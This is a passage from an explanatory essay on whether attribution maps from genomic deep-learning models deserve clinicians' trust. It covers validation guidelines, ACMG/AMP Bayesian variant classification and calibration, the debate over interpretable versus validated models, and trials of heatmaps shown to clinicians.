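The survey's percentages are less exact than they look. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted the data from the papers, then checked its answers in a second pass. One of the researchers compared its output with manual labels for 100 random papers and found 98% agreement overall. Agreement on the number of methods was 100%, so the 86% figure is probably sound. Agreement on the type of validation was 96%, and a 4% error rate is larger than the 2.81% the survey reports for laboratory checks. A random 100 papers would contain only about three with such checks, so the comparison barely tested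 the 2.81% figure. The true share could be a few percentage points higher, but it would still be small.

The search also extended well beyond DNA-sequence models. It covered abstracts that combined terms such as "SHAP" or "feature importance" with terms such as "protein", "gene expression" or "proteomics", and Zhou and colleagues describe no step for removing irrelevant results. Many of the papers probably explain models of proteins or of gene-activity tables. The search terms didn't include "DeepLIFT" or "in silico mutagenesis", so the search would have missed a paper that used those methods on DNA unless its abstract also contained a general word such as "interpretability". The survey is good evidence of lax practice across molecular biology, but papers on DNA models might do somewhat better or worse.

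### Seven guidelines and what they cost

Zhou and colleagues compare their proposed remedy to the rules for clinical trials. They sort seven guidelines by the effort they require and say that every study reporting explanations should follow the four low-effort ones.

| Guideline | Effort, according to Zhou and colleagues | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Use at least three methods of different kinds | Low | They may measure different quantities |
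| Compare with random scores and shuffled sequences | Low | Few |
| Set numerical criteria before looking at the maps | Low | The reference may be incomplete |
| Report results for all test sequences | Low | Computing time for large models |
| Test faithfulness against random masking | Moderate | The result depends on what replaces the masked bases |
| Test separately by confidence, sequence composition and function | Moderate | Small groups give noisy results |
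| Pick laboratory targets at random within score levels, register them in advance and report every result | High | Cost of the experiments |

Running random and shuffled controls and writing down the criteria in advance take little effort, so there seems to be little reason to skip them. Reporting on all the test sequences is just as sensible but can require a lot of computation. ISM on 4,000 sequences of 1,000 bases takes 12 million predictions, which is easy for a small convolutional network but very slow for a large model. In that case, a random sample would do nearly as well. With 400 sequences, the estimated share of maps that find the motif would usually fall within five percentage points of the true share.

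The demand for three methods is more debatable, because Zhou and colleagues tell researchers to stop if the methods strongly disagree, since the explanations are then likely to be unreliable. In the two-site example, however, single-site removal and integrated gradients disagree about the OR network although each is right about its own quantity, and following this rule would mean discarding both. Methods can also agree because they share the same mistake, as DeepLIFT and integrated gradients can when they use the same baseline. It would be more useful to choose methods that measure the same quantity and, where they disagree, to make the disputed edit and run the network again.

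The laboratory guideline is practical for a reporter assay that measures thousands of sequences at once, but much less so for genome edits in animals, where each target may take months. Zhou and colleagues ask teams to follow it only if they have already decided to run experiments, which seems fair. They also want the targets to include known functional elements with low scores in the map.

None of the seven guidelines requires researchers to retrain the network and check whether the map stays much the same, or to confirm that the model responds to a motif before grading its map against that motif. Both checks would help a biologist decide whether a poor result came from the model or from the explanation.

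### What geneticists say they want

Surveys of clinicians measure how much they trust AI, which can differ from how much they should. For the preprint *Artificial intelligence in clinical genetics*, Berkstresser, Ledgister Hanchard and colleagues (2025) surveyed 215 genetics clinicians and students in the United States between October 2023 and June 2024. Of those who answered, 62.3% were comfortable using AI in their practice and 70.9% agreed that it gives reliable outputs, but 81.9% wanted further regulation before adopting it. More than a quarter of the respondents were genetic counselling students, so the results don't reflect only the views of working clinicians.

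Among genetic counsellors, 84.6% considered the outputs reliable, compared with 51.9% of medical geneticists. Counsellors also seemed more supportive of regulation (97.5% against 67.9%), but this comparison is less certain because the published counts for the separate professions add up to more than the total given for all clinicians.

Many respondents didn't know how much AI they were already using. About 48% of the clinicians at first reported some use in the clinic, and 76% did after reading a short tutorial that described common applications. Clinicians who hadn't noticed that a test result came from AI can't have weighed its reliability, so some of those who said they were comfortable with AI had little basis for saying so. The survey covered AI in general, including chatbots and facial-image tools, and doesn't show how geneticists would respond to an attribution map.

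In *Workflow analysis and evaluation of a next-generation phenotyping tool*, Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 geneticists at German university hospitals about Face2Gene, which suggests genetic syndromes from a photograph of the patient's face. Nine said transparency would make them more willing to accept AI, and ten said the same of data protection. Nine worried about misuse and eight about trusting the tool too much.

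One of them said that transparency helps acceptance "even if I can't always fully understand everything". This person partly wanted to know what happens to patient data, and others wanted to know who had built the tool and what data it had been trained on. An attribution map provides none of this information. The remark also shows how an explanation could make people more willing to accept a tool without anyone checking the explanation.

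Most interviewees liked Face2Gene and used it routinely, but one said they would never make a diagnosis from it without molecular evidence. The interviewees were comfortable using an opaque tool because a genetic test would confirm or rule out its suggestion. Clinicians would use a program that assesses non-coding mutations later in the process, when they already have the sequence and may have no further test to check the program's result.

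### How a prediction becomes evidence about a patient

Clinical laboratories already have rules for using computer predictions, and these rules depend on how often the predictions are right. Two American bodies, the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) and the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG), issued the main standards in 2015, which sort variants into five classes: pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. The practice guidelines of the UK professional body ACGS (2024) build on these standards.

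Under these standards, each kind of evidence has a code. Computer predictions count as PP3 if they suggest a variant is harmful and BP4 if they suggest it is harmless. Laboratories can convert the codes into points, with negative points for evidence that a variant is harmless. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* gives one point for supporting evidence, two for moderate and four for strong.

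The points have a probabilistic meaning. A likelihood ratio states how many times more common a given score is among pathogenic variants than among benign ones. The usual scheme sets the ratio for very strong evidence at 350 and starts from a 10% chance that a variant is pathogenic, as *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* describes. If very strong evidence is worth eight points, each point multiplies the odds by $350^{1/8}$, or about 2.1. With $n$ points in total, the odds that the variant is pathogenic are

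$$\text{odds} = \frac{1}{9} \times 350^{\,n/8}$$

where 1/9 is the starting chance of 10% written as odds. The table works this out for several totals. The class boundaries come from *Genetic determinants of testicular sperm extraction outcomes*, an infertility study that used the points system.

| Total points | Chance that the variant is pathogenic | Class |
|---|---|---|
| −7 | 0.07% | Benign |
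| −1 | 5% | Likely benign |
| 0 | 10% | Uncertain |
| 4 | 68% | Uncertain |
| 6 | 90% | Likely pathogenic |
| 10 | 99.4% | Pathogenic |

A strong prediction is worth four points, which alone leaves the variant in the uncertain class. The laboratory needs at least two more points from other evidence, such as an experiment or a finding that the variant tracks with the disease in a family.

Laboratories used to treat all predictions as supporting evidence at most, and only when several lines of computational evidence agreed. *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations* (Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues, 2022) replaced that limit with evidence strengths based on each tool's measured performance on missense variants, which change one amino acid in a protein. ClinGen is a resource that curates which genes and variants matter in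 the clinic.

To calibrate a tool, researchers take variants that experts have already classified and estimate what share of those with similar scores are pathogenic. They then adjust for the 10% starting chance that a variant is pathogenic and convert the result into a likelihood ratio. Some tools calibrated this way could supply strong evidence that a variant is pathogenic, or very strong evidence that it is benign.

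*ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants* tested AlphaMissense, a neural network that scores missense variants from 0 to 1, on the gene BRCA1. Harmful variants in this gene raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Scores of at least 0.75 had a likelihood ratio of about 7 in favour of harm, and scores of at most 0.65 had a ratio of about 7.5 against it. Both count as moderate evidence, since strong evidence requires a ratio of about 18.7. The 78 variants (5%) that scored in between received no evidence points for or against harm.

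Some geneticists worried that the new limits would label too many variants as strongly suspect. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* examined the genomes of 300 people with rare diseases and found a median of one strongly suspect rare missense variant per person (range zero to four). This eases the worry, but it doesn't show that those variants caused disease.

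The calibration does not use explanations, so a model's scores would earn the same points whether the attribution maps printed beside them were faithful or random. A laboratory also should not add points for a convincing map. If a model predicts that a mutation is harmful and its map highlights a GATA1 site at the same spot, counting both would count the same evidence twice, because both come from the same network. The map could still be useful if it led someone to test the site, because the experiment would be new evidence.

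These calibrations cover missense variants, but most models explained with attribution maps predict the effects of non-coding DNA. A regulatory model would need its own calibration on non-coding variants with known effects. It might also need separate thresholds for promoters and distant enhancers if its raw scores aren't comparable between them. Even for missense variants, thresholds fitted to one gene can give a variant different points than thresholds fitted to the whole genome, which can change its class.

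### The draft that will replace the 2015 rules

The ACMG and AMP are now writing version 4.0 of the standards with ClinGen and the College of American Pathologists. Version 4.0 keeps the five classes and adopts a Bayesian points system throughout, according to the programme for an ACMG conference session (2025). *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification* (Biesecker, Rehm and colleagues, 2026) describes flow diagrams that guide laboratory staff through the evidence, and a pilot of the draft in clinical laboratories. ClinGen warns that its calculator for the pilot is not for clinical use.

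In *AI in variant analysis* (June 2026), Wilk, Taluri and colleagues still called version 4 "upcoming". About 35–37% of variants associated with rare disease and cancer are currently classed as uncertain. They say version 4 will divide this class into high, mid and low tiers so that laboratories can follow up the most suspicious variants. A prediction that can't settle a variant's class could therefore still help to decide which variants to investigate, which is closer to how a biologist would use it.

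Wilk and colleagues recommend explainable AI, partly because the clinician remains legally responsible for acting on a wrong classification. They discuss two quite different kinds of explanation. The first is a log of the databases and rules a program used, which a laboratory can check line by line. The second is a ranking of the features that drove a prediction, which has all the problems of attribution maps. A log would help a clinician reconstruct and defend a decision, whereas an unfaithful ranking might reassure the clinician at the time and be hard to defend later.

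### Explanations in a clinician's own terms

Part of the resistance to explanations may come from their form. Abe, Tago and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Estimating Pathogenicity of Genetic Variants Using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs*, argue that raw contribution scores are little use to physicians. The scores lack the surrounding facts, ignore what physicians consider important and appear in an unfamiliar format. Their program instead writes sentences that follow the ACMG guidelines. To decide which sentences to show, it calculates

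$$\text{X-Factor} = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\text{X-Contribution} \times \text{X-Impact})$$

where X-Contribution is how much an item contributed to the network's prediction and X-Impact is a preset value for how much physicians care about that kind of item.

Multiplying each contribution by X-Impact makes the explanation easier to read but probably less faithful. Suppose one item has a contribution of 0.8 and an X-Impact of 1, and another has a contribution of 0.2 and an X-Impact of 5. The products are 0.8 and 1.0, so the program ranks the second item higher even though the network relied on it only a quarter as much. The multiplication moves the explanation towards what physicians expect to see, which is close to the definition of plausibility.

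Abe and colleagues also trained separate networks for prediction and explanation. They measured the accuracy of a network that had no access to the studied variant's entry in ClinVar, a public database of classified variants, because that entry contains the answer. The network they explained had access to the entry in half of the cases. Using separate networks was a reasonable way to avoid inflating the accuracy, but it means the explanations don't describe the network whose accuracy they measured.

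### Readable models or validated ones

Critics of black-box medicine disagree about whether a model needs to be understandable at all, and the best-known arguments come from outside genomics. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) argues that explaining an opaque model afterwards is the wrong approach. An explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it, so Rudin reasons that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If one explanation in ten is wrong and users can't tell which, they have reason to distrust all of them. Rudin also disputes the common belief that understandable models are less accurate, at least for data whose features are already meaningful.

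*Toward Advanced Quantitative Prediction of Missense Variant Effects* (De la Cruz, 2026) offers some evidence from genetics that a readable model can perform as well as an opaque one. Its model, QAFIsplit, first estimates how well a position in a protein tolerates mutation, then how far the particular substitution departs from that tolerance. De la Cruz reports that QAFIsplit beat AlphaMissense in most protein domains on laboratory measurements and matched established clinical tools. These are the developer's own results, and they concern proteins. If they hold up, a laboratory would have little reason to prefer the opaque AlphaMissense in those domains.

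Rudin's argument is harder to apply to regulatory DNA. Her claim about accuracy mainly concerns features that are meaningful on their own, such as age or blood pressure, whereas a single DNA letter means nothing without its neighbours. Some networks for regulatory DNA have interpretable parts, but they either restrict how motifs can combine or rely on an opaque component for some of the combining.

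London (2019) takes the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades because they had evidence that it worked, even though they didn't know how. Plausible theories of mechanism have often misled medicine, so a demand for explanations could lead hospitals to choose a less accurate system and harm patients. He wants regulators to require careful validation and limit each system to uses where it has proved reliable. ClinGen's calibration follows much the same reasoning.

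A defender of explanations can reply that validation depends on the cases used. The measured error rate may not apply to a patient whose variant is in a gene with few classified variants. Validation can also be circular, because experts may have used older prediction programs when they classified the variants. Abe and colleagues left some such programs out of their model's inputs for this reason. A map of one variant wouldn't reveal either problem, so London could accept both points and answer that the remedy is better validation, such as testing against laboratory measurements that no prediction program influenced.

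In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that a heatmap on a chest X-ray shows which area influenced the model's output but not whether the model used that area sensibly. Doctors have to judge that themselves, and they tend to assume that the model relied on the same features a doctor would have. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore advise against relying on such explanations for decisions about individual patients, but they think explanations can help developers audit a whole model.

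A DNA logo has the same gap, because tall letters over a GATA motif don't show whether the network treats the site as an activator, a repressor or just a sign that the sequence came from an open region. The discovery of Tn5's preferences also fits their argument, since it relied on patterns that recurred across many maps rather than on a single map.

The strongest argument for giving clinicians explanations is that they need a way to contest a prediction. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026), a study of heart-failure warnings, says that explanations can help clinicians compare a model's reasoning with their own knowledge and decide when to overrule it. Experiments can test whether explanations have this effect.

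### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

The available trials come from other branches of medicine. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 457 hospital clinicians in the United States to see AI predictions with or without heatmaps. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the models were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in very old patients, and their heatmaps highlighted parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis.

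| What clinicians saw | Change from the 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points |
| Standard AI with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

Showing clinicians the heatmaps, which should have revealed that the models were biased, recovered only about two of the 11 lost points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The clinicians were reading written cases and might have been more careful with real patients. Still, the result is fairly direct evidence that doctors can't be relied on to spot a faulty model by looking at its explanation.

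A later experiment suggests that explanations can make physicians accept AI advice more quickly. Prinster and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, gave 220 physicians AI advice on chest X-rays. When the advice was correct, physicians were more accurate with explanations that marked a location on the image than with explanations that described similar past cases. The marked locations didn't protect physicians from incorrect advice, and physicians accepted advice more quickly when it included them. Haas and colleagues describe another study in which radiologists with heatmaps were more accurate overall than those using a black-box system, but overruled the system's wrong outputs less often.

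For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 British clinicians and showed them a heart trace with coloured highlighting. One said the highlighting "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws". Most didn't need to know how an algorithm reached its answer if they could rely on its accuracy, and one in emergency medicine wanted to know less because there was already too much to take in.

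Clinicians may like an explanation that doesn't help them spot errors. Haas and colleagues asked 15 German cardiovascular professionals to compare three kinds of explanation, and most preferred SHAP because its graph was easy to read. All three explanations concerned the same patient and prediction, so the study couldn't show whether SHAP would help anyone recognise a wrong prediction.

None of these studies gave a geneticist an attribution map from a DNA model, so their results might not apply to geneticists who use one. A radiologist can look at the highlighted part of an X-ray and see whether anything is wrong there, but a geneticist can't tell by looking at a highlighted motif whether a protein binds it in the patient's cells. That could make geneticists more cautious or more reliant on whether the motif looks familiar.

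### When more confidence is not more accuracy

Trust is warranted to the extent that people rely on a model more when it is right and less when it is wrong. A convincing but unfaithful map can raise reliance in both cases. Suppose a model classifies 100 variants and gets 80 right, and suppose that overruling a wrong classification always corrects it. A clinician might respond in three ways:

| What the clinician sees | Wrong classifications overruled (of 20) | Right classifications overruled (of 80) | Agreement with the model | Final accuracy |
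|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 12 | 8 | 80% | 84% |
| With a map that always looks convincing | 6 | 4 | 90% | 82% |
| With a map that tends to look odd when the model is wrong | 16 | 4 | 80% | 92% |

The convincing map makes the clinician agree with the model more often and get slightly worse results, though it would probably still do well in a survey about confidence. The map in the last row leaves overall agreement unchanged but raises accuracy by eight points, because the clinician overrules the model in the right cases.

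A map must be faithful to expose an error in how the model reached its prediction, but faithfulness may not be enough. A geneticist might dismiss a faithful map of the GC-counting network as noise. If the prediction is wrong because the cell lacks GATA1 and the model has no information about that, a faithful map will show a perfect GATA1 site and look convincing.

A trial could test whether explanation maps give geneticists good reason to trust a model's predictions. Researchers would show geneticists a mixture of right and wrong predictions and randomly assign them to see no map, the model's own map or an equally tidy map from an untrained network. If the untrained network's maps raised the geneticists' confidence as much as the real ones did, and neither helped them overrule the wrong predictions, the real maps would not justify the extra trust.
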